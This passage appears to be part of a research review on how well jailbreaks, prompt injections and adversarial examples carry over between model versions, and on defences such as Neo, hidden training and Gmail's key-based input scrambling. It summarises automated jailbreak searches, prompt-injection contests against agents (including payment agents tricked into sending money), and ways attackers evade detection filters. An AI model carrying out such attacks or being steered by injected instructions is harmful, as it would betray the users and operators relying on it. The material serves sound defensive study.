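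The results for GPT-4 are hard to interpret for the same reason. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with worked examples in the prompt, accuracy under altered instructions fell from 87.7% for the first of four versions to 65.2% for the last. Accuracy on unaltered text also fell, from 87.1% to 68.5%, so most of the decline was unrelated to the attack.

Later versions did worse in some other tests too. At the smallest model size, Llama 3 refused less often than Llama 2 under two of the three jailbreak searches. Qwen3 resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors at 7 billion parameters but worse at 32 billion. The larger Qwen3 model did, however, refuse more harmful requests made without a jailbreak than earlier versions. The newest GPT-4o was generally better at resisting jailbreaks but no better at classifying altered text.

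Liu, Cong and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples to test whether safety training could produce such mixed results. The model became better at resisting jailbreaks but worse on three classification tasks. Because only the fine-tuning changed, this is better evidence of safety training's effects than any comparison between commercial releases.

They also repeated the classification tests every week in early 2024. GPT-3.5's results shifted in the week of 16 February, when OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from version 0613 to 0125. GPT-4's results barely changed. An old attack on a model accessed through such a name can suddenly work better or worse when the supplier switches versions.

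### Attacks carried across four Gemma generations

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer between four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The models tested had 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters. An automated search evolved a varied collection of jailbreaks against each generation, three times with different random seeds. Mitra then replayed each collection on the other three generations. A smaller language model judged the replies, and an attack succeeded only if the judge labelled the reply both harmful and not a refusal.

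Attack success rates ranged from 12.3% to 33.7% on the generation the attacks were evolved against, and from 1.4% to 7.9% on the other three generations. The table groups the twelve transfer results by the generation under attack and adds the success rate of 400 harmful requests with no attack.

| Generation attacked | Plain requests | Attacks evolved on it | Attacks from other generations |
|---|---|---|---|
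| Gemma 1 | 5.2% | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 5.2% | 19.0% | within 1.4–7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 11.3% | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% |

Attacks evolved on Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, about a fifth the success rate of attacks evolved on Gemma 4 itself. The 2.4% covers every attack in the collection, including the two thirds that had failed on Gemma 3. Even if all the successes on Gemma 4 came from attacks that had worked on Gemma 3, only about 7% of those working attacks carried over.

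The column for plain requests suggests that even less of the effect survived, since attacks from other generations did worse than plain requests on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The comparison is rough because the evolved collections and the 400 requests contain different mixes of topics, and some attacks disguise the text in ways that may garble the reply. Still, there is no sign that the old attacks helped an attacker on the two newer generations.

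Attacks lost much more of their effect between the Gemma models than among models fine-tuned from one base, where Tan and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks kept a third to a little over half of their success. The Gemma models differ in size, so none can simply have been trained further from another's weights. Any training data they share was not enough to keep the attacks working.

Retraining is not the only possible cause, however. Gemma 3 added image input, the models grew at every step, and Google may have changed the safety training each time. Success rates also fell much more for some kinds of request than for others, which suggests targeted fixes. Attacks asking for help with cybercrime succeeded 83.3% of the time on Gemma 3 and 1.9% on Gemma 4, while the success rate for those asking for misinformation fell only from 79.6% to 52.8%.

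Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 in every run, so robustness did not improve steadily. But three runs per model are too few to establish statistical significance, and the attack success rate on Gemma 2 varied from 9.7% to 30.6% between runs. The judge is another source of error. In an audit, a larger judge agreed with 34 of the 46 harmful labels that the smaller one had assigned.

### Counting every non-refusal as a success

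The first version of the Gemma study reached a very different result from the same attacks because it counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success. That definition includes harmless explanations, warnings and replies that miss the point, none of which give the attacker what they wanted. The next table shows retained success under both definitions.

| Generation attacked | Retained, harmful replies only | Non-refusals, attacks evolved on it | Non-refusals, attacks from other generations | Retained, all non-refusals |
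|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 22–37% | 59.4% | 49–52% | 82–88% |
| Gemma 3 | 13–20% | 68.7% | 44–46% | 64–67% |
| Gemma 4 | 11–23% | 33.9% | 14–18% | 41–53% |

Under the looser definition, attacks seem to keep between two fifths and nine tenths of their success across generations. Under the stricter one, they keep roughly a tenth to a third, because a replayed attack often still gets a reply but seldom a harmful one. The looser count inflated success by a factor of two to three on the generation an attack was evolved against and six to sixteen on the others, so taking the ratio does not cancel the error.

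The effect was largest for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The first version reported 100% success in every generation, while the corrected rates range from 15.7% to 34.3%. Mitra recommends reporting both measures and stating which one is the attack success rate.

A change in how often a model refuses can also look like a change in robustness. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to two generations of four model families and had people rate the harm in the replies. Professional testers wrote the prompts, half of them with images. The ranges in the table cover both kinds.

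| Older and newer model | Success on the older | Success on the newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 4–7% | 26–27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | under 3% | 19–20% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 63–72% | 50–60% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 32–36% | 34–35% |

The paper's own summary gives much smaller rises, of 8 points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and a 5-point fall for Qwen that these rates do not show. Only the direction of the first three changes is reliable. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused far fewer prompts outright, so some of the rise probably comes from prompts that the older models had declined.

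*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) separates changes in robustness from changes in how often a model answers. On a matched set of adversarial prompts, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. One automated search succeeded on 8.75% of prompts against the newer model and 5.02% against the older. Among prompts that each model answered, the rates were 12.1% and 9.7%, so the newer model's willingness to answer more prompts explained much of the gap. A second method, based on persuasion, still worked better on Fable 5.1 after the same adjustment, which suggests a real loss of robustness.

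### Old attacks replayed on newer releases

Public competitions provide large collections of attacks that worked on a known model at a known date. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people attacked 13 models and produced 8,648 successful prompt injections. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of these on every model in the contest and on two others. The replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

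The baseline for such a comparison should be below 100%, because many attacks failed when replayed on the same model they had originally worked on. On the more robust models, replayed attacks succeeded only 50% of the time or somewhat more. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a person who submits many attempts will keep some that succeeded by chance. The 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also inflated, because the collection includes attacks chosen for having worked on that model but none chosen for working on Gemini 3 Pro.

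Attacks carried over much better when they had beaten a more robust model. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If the next release is better defended than the last, attacks collected from a weakly defended version should be the first to stop working.

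*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition with 22 models, in which attacks transferred especially well between models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Shared weights, shared data and similar safety training could each explain this. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition.

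*APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attempts to make a payment agent send money without permission on 14 models. Only 83 worked on at least one model, and none worked on more than five. Based on the published counts, an attack that worked on one model had about a 9% chance of working on any given other model. Switching models would probably have stopped a known attack, but these models are not successive releases.

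One model update can make old attacks much less effective while another barely weakens them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports tests using a fixed set of prompt injections from a competition, in which the attacker had up to 15 tries at each scenario. The chance of at least one success fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, but only from 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

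Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give false reassurance, and it also tested Opus 5 with an automated attacker that refines its attempts. For coding tasks, the company tuned the attacker on earlier models before using it on Opus 5. The attacker's success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% on Opus 4.8 to 0.56% on Opus 5, with extended reasoning on for both. In tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, the success rate of an attacker tuned directly on the test scenarios fell from 7.14% to 0.54%. Opus 5 was therefore harder to fool in general, not only with old attacks.

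OpenAI's results show most clearly how training against attacks affects the success of replayed attacks. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human-written attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. They had kept these attacks out of its training but had trained it on many automatically generated prompt injections. The defence rate against one category of direct attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

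New attacks still worked against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts on the same kind of scenario as in the competition. Attacks that the developers had held out of training, including the strongest automated ones, and attacks on held-out types of task succeeded between 11% and nearly 50% of the time. The zero success rate of the 2025 collection therefore overstated the model's resistance to attacks in general.

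When replayed, attacks saved from the automated attacker's training against models up to GPT-5.5 worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models in the comparison as on the later ones. KataGo's opponents also did better against earlier versions, but Kim and Lee's image attacks did not. The difference probably arose because OpenAI and KataGo's developer were training their models to resist the attacks.

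## Versions built to resist attacks on their predecessors

OpenAI and KataGo's developer weakened old attacks by making their models harder to fool. The owner of a leaked model can instead aim for a replacement that does the same job but fails on different inputs. The goal is to lower retained success, even if an attack computed directly on the replacement would work as well as ever. That weakness matters little while the replacement's weights stay secret, because the attacker can compute attacks only on the versions that have leaked.

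New training data would help but can be very expensive. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) cite a set of about 10,000 skin lesion images that took 20 years to collect. They ask how many model leaks an owner can recover from by training new versions on the old data.

Each leak makes the next replacement harder to protect. After three leaks, the attacker can compute a compound attack on all three versions. Like an attack computed on several copies trained from different random seeds, it comes to depend on weaknesses that all the versions share. The fourth version is trained for the same task on the same data, so it probably has those weaknesses too.

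### Ensembles trained for low mutual transfer

Researchers first tried to reduce transfer within ensembles, groups of models that classify each input together. If an adversarial example fools one member but not the others, the group can still give the right answer.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, start from the view that models trained on the same data learn the same fragile features. Their method takes two training images, x and s, and searches within a small distance of s for an image z that model i represents almost as it represents x:

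z = the image within ε of s that minimizes ‖hᵢ(z) − hᵢ(x)‖²

Here hᵢ is the output of a randomly chosen hidden layer. To a person, z looks like s, but model i treats it like x. The other models then train to give z the label of s, which teaches them not to depend on the features that mislead model i. The models take turns in both roles. In adversarial training, by contrast, a model trains on examples that fool it. A DVERGE member can therefore keep fragile features of its own, which helps its accuracy on clean images.

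In an ensemble of three small ResNets trained with DVERGE on CIFAR-10, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one model also fooled another, with perturbations limited to about 8/255. This rate was 60% to 70% with an earlier method that diversifies the models' output scores, and above 80% for one pair of models with another that pushes their input gradients apart. Direct attacks on the individual DVERGE models still worked well, by design.

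*TRS* (2021) describes a penalty that applies to every pair of models during training:

total loss = average over models of the cross-entropy + average over pairs of the penalty

The owner trains the versions together, with a penalty that discourages similar input gradients and steep changes in the loss. The penalty compares the gradients of every pair of models, so training takes much more computation as the number of versions grows. Three models have three pairs, but eight have 28. Because the models train together, the owner must also decide how many versions to make before the first leak.

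A method that works for an ensemble of three models may not work for a longer series of versions. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* cites a transfer rate of 79% between pairs of DVERGE models in an ensemble of five. Yang and colleagues found that larger ensembles resisted transferred attacks better, but an ensemble's combined output can become more resistant even while pairs of its members share more weaknesses. An owner who deploys one member at a time does not get the benefit of the combined output.

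Shan and colleagues tested several such methods by deploying one model at a time and leaking it to the attacker before deploying the next. They counted how many leaks each method could withstand before targeted attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time. Across four image tasks and three attacks, TRS withstood an average of 0.1 to 0.9 leaks. A method that trains each model on one-step attacks made from the others withstood 0.2 to 1.7. Varying the models' designs and training algorithms as well raised the maximum only to 1.8. TRS also reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 78.5% to 68%.

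### Neo's hidden data and filter

Because low transfer proved so hard to achieve, Shan and colleagues built a system, Neo, that tries to recognize attacks that do transfer. Each version trains from scratch on the original data plus hidden data, which are additional images unrelated to the task:

total loss = loss on the task's images + λ · loss on the hidden images

The constant λ sets the weight of the hidden images. An image generator trained on photographs of faces produces a different set of hidden images for each class and each version. One version of an object classifier might learn to label one kind of generated face "cat" and another kind "ship", while the next version learns different pairings. Another term in the loss mixes the hidden representations of ordinary and hidden images, so that an attacker cannot avoid the effect of the hidden data by targeting only ordinary cats. The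 added data lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

Hidden data alone barely protected the next version. Targeted attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on average on the leaked versions and 86.6% on the next one.

The filter relies on the attack's tendency to overfit its source model, which usually leaves a higher loss on the replacement even when the attack fools both versions. For an incoming input x, let y be the label that the new version gives it. Neo computes the largest gap between the new version's loss and any leaked version's loss:

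gap(x) = the largest value, over leaked versions j, of L(new version, x, y) − L(version j, x, y)

Neo blocks an input when the gap between its losses on the leaked and new versions exceeds a threshold. Suppose the leaked version gives an attacked image's false label a probability of 99.9% and the new version gives it 40%. The losses are about 0.001 and 0.92, a gap of 0.92. If the two versions give a clean image's label 97% and 95%, the gap is only 0.02. The main tests used a threshold at which Neo would wrongly block 5% of clean inputs.

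After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks. A compound attack overfits less to any one version, so the gap shrinks as leaks accumulate. On CIFAR-10, the gap for PGD attacks fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven. The filter then caught 81% of attacks, so at most 19% got past it, just under the 20% limit. The table gives the average number of leaks an owner could survive.

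| Task | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Skin lesions | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

(EAD is a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that measures the size of the change differently.)

Larger perturbation budgets usually help an attack survive retraining, but they made Neo more effective, because stronger attacks fit the leaked versions more closely and leave a larger gap for the filter to detect.

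Neo's protection has drawbacks. Blocking one clean input in twenty may be unacceptable for many services, and with a threshold that blocked no clean inputs, Neo withstood only about four leaks. It also runs every leaked version on every input, so after seven leaks, classifying an ImageNet picture took 91 milliseconds instead of 13. The server stores all the leaked versions for the filter, so an attacker who first breaks in after seven leaks gets all seven at once.

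### Attacks designed to avoid the filter

Shan and colleagues prove a simple form of the filter's guarantee, for a squared loss and models that are linear near the attacked input. Let D be the difference between the two models' outputs there. The attacker has reduced the loss on the leaked version to at most γ, so that model's error r lies between −√γ and √γ. The new model's error is r − D, and therefore

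gap in loss = (r − D)² − r² = D² − 2rD ≥ D · (D − 2√γ)

With γ = 0.01 and D = 0.4, the gap is at least 0.08, eight times the largest possible loss on the leaked version. The formula also suggests that an attacker could evade the filter by stopping optimization early. A less optimized attack has a larger γ, and the guarantee disappears once 2√γ exceeds D. But such an attack is also less likely to fool the new version, so the attacker has to find a balance.

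In one test, the attacker moved each example away from the point of lowest loss by exactly the filter's threshold. Fewer than 36% of these examples fooled the new version. Of those that did, 37% got past the filter, far more than with ordinary PGD, but the attack still reduced the number of leaks the defense could survive by less than one. Randomly resizing the image or deleting pixels during the attack reduced that number by at most one.

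Other attackers altered the leaked models, hoping to make them more like the next version. Randomly deleting up to 30% of a model's weights and retraining it on a small dataset lowered the number of survivable leaks to 5.5. Trying to erase the hidden data's influence and then adding new hidden data lowered it by up to 1.7, to 5.4 on CIFAR-10 with PGD.

These attackers had only 10% of the original training data, too little to train good versions of their own from scratch. That limit is realistic for skin lesion data, which are scarce, but not for file-type data or ordinary photographs, which anyone can collect in bulk. Shan and colleagues expect that stronger attacks on Neo are possible.

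### Choosing hidden data by greedy search

Two years after Neo, three of its five designers and a new colleague proposed hidden training, a method meant to make model versions less alike, in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*. Neo picked its hidden images at random, whereas hidden training chooses them to defeat compound attacks.

The owner first chooses a class to protect, one that attackers might want the model to give as a wrong answer. An ordinary classifier, trained on the original data, turns each image into a list of features. The method takes images at the edge of each class and multiplies their features by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5 to get points further out from the class. For each point, it alters 2,000 generated images until their features match that point, then gives them the protected class's label. It then trains a new model from scratch on the original data plus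 some of these images, equal in number to 20% of the protected class's original training images. The images added for any one model all match the same point, because images spread over many points could pull the decision boundary in directions that cancel out.

The researchers trained 50 such models for each task. To choose each version, they computed a compound attack on all the earlier ones and picked the model on which it succeeded least often. This greedy search makes the best choice at each step without planning for later ones. The owner does not have to know in advance how many versions will be needed.

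The table shows results for sequences of eight versions. Every attack targeted the protected class, and the pairwise figures include only examples that fooled the earlier model.

| Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, hidden training | Average transfer from one version to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% |
| Skin lesions | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% |
| Faces | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% |

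Compound attacks still worked despite the low pairwise rates. The next table shows how often an attack computed jointly on all earlier versions succeeded on CIFAR-10. The "cautious" attacker uses only examples that fool every leaked version, while the ordinary attacker uses examples that fool at least one. The filter in the table is Neo's.

| Version under attack | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
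| Ordinary attacker | 7% | 26% | 35% | 51% | 61% | 71% | 75% |
| Cautious attacker | 7% | 27% | 36% | 54% | 66% | 77% | 84% |
| Ordinary attacker, with filter | 1% | 7% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| Cautious attacker, with filter | 2% | 6% | 10% | 21% | 25% | 27% | 28% |

At version eight, the ordinary attacker succeeds 75.2% of the time without the filter and 22.5% with it. Under Neo's 20% limit on attack success, hidden training withstands one leak without the filter and four with it.

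Hidden training protected the CIFAR-10 versions better than new starting weights, a new order of the training data, TRS or Neo's random choice of hidden images. With Neo's random images, compound attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time from version three onward. At version eight, attacks on these models succeeded 99.9% of the time without the filter and 56% with it.

The retest's 56% success rate conflicts with Shan and colleagues' estimate that Neo survives about seven leaks on CIFAR-10, which implies a success rate of about 20% at version eight. The retest used 20 training epochs instead of 100 and added hidden data to only one class instead of all ten, which may explain some of the difference.

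The rates for hidden training may be slightly optimistic. The greedy search ranks candidate models by attacks computed on test images, so if the final measurements reused those images, the selected models would look better than they would on new ones. The protection also covers only the chosen class. With three protected classes instead of one, attack success at version eight rose from 75% to 86% without the filter and from 22.5% to 27% with it. An untargeted attacker would probably do better, since any wrong answer counts as a success.

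Training 50 models takes much more compute than retraining with a new seed, but it took less than TRS. On CIFAR-10, one epoch took 29 minutes for all 50 candidates and more than 100 minutes for eight TRS models.

### A linear example with two alternating boundaries

The researchers also analysed hidden training on a small two-dimensional problem, where they could calculate transfer exactly. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the straight line that stays as far as possible from the training data of both. This line is unique, so only new data can move it, not new starting weights or a new data order.

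The input is a point (x, y) with y between −30 and 30. The true class is plus if x is at least 0.1 or lies between −0.1 and 0, and minus otherwise. The training data fill two discs of radius 1, one centred at (100, 0) for plus and one at (−100, 0) for minus. The owner adds one hidden point labelled plus to tilt the decision boundary. A version's attackable region is the minus-class area that the version labels plus. A compound attack's success against a new version is the share of the earlier versions' combined attackable region that also lies in the new version's attackable region.

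Version 1 uses the line y = 7x − 0.7. In general, the attackable region of a line y = 7x − b has the area

S(b) = (30 − 0.7 − b)² / 14 + 0.1 · (30 − b + 0.35)

The first term is a triangle to the left of x = −0.1, and the second is a thin strip between 0 and 0.1. For b = 0.7, the area is 58.43 + 2.97 = 61.39, allowing for rounding. Version 2 uses the mirror image, y = −7x + 0.7, whose region has the same area. The two regions lie on opposite sides of the horizontal axis, so no attack on version 1 works on version 2.

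Version 3 needs a third line, and its region must overlap one of the first two regions. This line is parallel to version 1's and shifted so that its region is smaller. Version 4 is the mirror image of version 3, and later versions continue the pattern. For an even number of versions N, each shift is 12/(N/2 − 1), and version 3's value of b is 0.7 plus one shift. All of version 3's errors lie within version 1's region, so a compound attack from versions 1 and 2 succeeds against version 3 with probability S(b) / (2 · 61.39).

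| Planned versions (N) | Shift | b for version 3 | Attackable area | Success on version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 12.7 | 21.45 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.7 | 38.85 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.7 | 45.79 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.7 | 49.48 | 0.40 |

The paper's appendix gives the same four values, but its main-text table gives 0.37 for six versions and 0.40 for eight. The appendix gives those values for eight and ten versions, so two entries in the table seem to have moved up one place.

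Compound attacks become less successful against later versions in this example, the opposite of what happened with neural networks. With eight planned versions, the success rate is 37% on versions 3 and 4, 26% on versions 5 and 6, and 17% on versions 7 and 8, because each new region is smaller than the last. But the size of the shift depends on the total number of versions, so the owner has to know that number in advance, a requirement the greedy method is supposed to avoid. These rates are also calculated for an attacker who draws evenly from all earlier regions. An attacker who noticed the alternation could attack version 5 using only points from version 3's region, and would succeed 71% of the time.

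A more basic problem with the example is that one hidden point labelled plus cannot produce these lines. Such a point can only extend the plus data towards the minus data. Because the two discs are the same distance from the centre, the best separating line must then cross the horizontal axis at zero or to the left of it, but the example's lines cross it at 0.1 or further right. The calculation therefore shows how overlapping regions limit a sequence of versions, but hidden training could not produce the models it describes from these data.

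### Moving targets

Some defences replace the model regularly without waiting for a leak. They mainly target attackers who find an adversarial example by repeatedly querying a live system and then reuse it. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes a system that uses a pool of ten models to answer queries and discards the whole pool after a set number of queries.

All the models come from one trained base. To make each one, the system adds random noise to the weights of a copy of the base, then retrains the copy on images transformed in a particular way, such as by shifting or rotating them. Some models also undergo adversarial training. A detector estimates how far each input lies from the training data. It sends unusual inputs to the adversarially trained models and the rest to the others. The system then returns the prediction of the most confident model in the chosen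 group.

Amich and colleagues acknowledge that models made from one base, like fine-tuned models, usually share many adversarial examples, and the transformed images are meant to reduce this overlap. They report that Morphence-2.0 resisted attacks better than a single adversarially trained model while preserving clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the white-box attackers in these tests had access only to the base model, not to any model in a pool. Amich and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew the whole method would still struggle to reproduce the exact pool. An attacker may not need the exact pool, though, since models from another pool made the same way could serve as substitutes.

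Frequent replacement also requires a steady supply of models. To avoid running out, the time needed to use up the waiting pools must exceed the time needed to make a new one:

waiting pools × queries per pool × time per query > time to make a pool

The tests used five pools and 1,000 queries per pool. If each query took 10 milliseconds, a busy service would use up five waiting pools in 50 seconds.

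Models trained on transformed images may differ less than they seem to. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, attacked ensembles in which each member was trained on images changed by one particular transformation. If the transformation is reversible, such as a shift, flip or rotation, an attacker can apply it to an image, compute the attack on the model trained with it, and then undo it. PGD examples made this way fooled other members 59.7% of the time on average, and attacking a single member reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.6% on average. With irreversible transformations, such as compression and noise, accuracy under PGD was around 50%, and adding more models hardly helped.

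### Gmail's secret scrambling

Gmail's defence had to withstand an attacker with far more resources than Neo's. In the tests of Magika, the file-type classifier, the attacker knew the private model's training method, had similar data and could train many substitute models, but did not have the private model's weights or any secret settings. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports tests of five defences besides new seeds, and only the last held up against many substitutes.

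The first such version was a private model with a different architecture. Attacks computed on a single public model transferred to it notably less often than they did between models of the same design. Attackers could make up some of the difference by training substitute models with varying numbers of layers and layer sizes, but this did not guarantee success.

Changing which parts of each file the model reads had a larger effect at first. The team kept the total at 1,536 bytes but moved the three slices by up to a few hundred bytes, to positions the attacker did not know. This greatly reduced transfer from a single substitute model. But an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions raised the success rate above 90%. By sending test files and observing the answers, the attacker narrowed down the likely positions and needed fewer substitutes.

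Adversarial training caused more errors on ordinary users' clean files. During training, the team computed attacks on the public model and taught the private model to label the altered files correctly. This worked against attacks that changed no more bytes than those used in training, but with more bytes the attacks soon succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on clean files fell from 99% to 97% when training covered attacks of 10 bytes, and below 90% when it covered 15.

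The fourth defence directly targeted the angle between the two models' input gradients. The team changed the model that it would publish and kept the original private. They fine-tuned the public copy for ten epochs with a penalty on the cosine between its input gradient and the private model's:

total loss = cross-entropy of the public model + λ · cosine similarity of the two input gradients

Pushing a public model's gradient away from the private model's left the public model accurate and made attacks computed on it transfer less well to the private model. However, an attacker who knew the method could use it to make more substitutes, and the number of bytes needed for a 90% success rate fell sharply as the number of substitutes grew. The method therefore does little to hide the weaknesses that other substitutes reveal.

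Gmail adopted the fifth defence, which scrambles the input with a secret key before the classifier reads it. The scrambling uses one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher that repeatedly substitutes, rearranges and mixes bytes. The system splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block separately, and the private model learns from files scrambled with the same key. Without the key, an attacker therefore cannot predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input. Full encryption would hide the patterns the classifier needs, and even a few more rounds reduced accuracy significantly. One round preserved most of the accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

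To test this defence, the team trained 512 substitutes, each with its own key and seed, and computed attacks that fooled all of them together. Even with 50 changed bytes, attacks on the private model succeeded only 20% of the time, whereas an attack from a single reseeded copy of the undefended model succeeded 35% of the time with ten. Some of the successes against the private model may be ordinary classification errors, because changing 50 bytes at random can also confuse it.

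Input slices probably give a different result because they have far fewer possible secrets than AES does. Moving three slices by a few hundred bytes produces a limited set of similar inputs, which thousands of substitute models can cover. There are far too many AES keys to sample, and models with different keys probably have nearly unrelated input gradients. If the cosine between any two of these gradients is close to zero, averaging over more substitutes helps the attacker very little.

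The 512 substitutes also give a rough idea of how the defence would perform after many leaks, because each resembles an earlier version with a different key. After a leak, Gmail could train a new model with a new key, and an attack on the old one would probably lose most of its effect, though the team did not test this. An attacker who obtained the current weights and key could still attack the model directly, and one who could send many queries could search for an adversarial example without a substitute.

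The team suspects that scrambling works for Magika because file types differ so clearly that a classifier can recognize them even when scrambled. On harder tasks with subtler patterns, the same scrambling could reduce accuracy much more. DVERGE, Neo and hidden training avoid that problem because they leave the input unchanged, but their versions share more weaknesses with one another.
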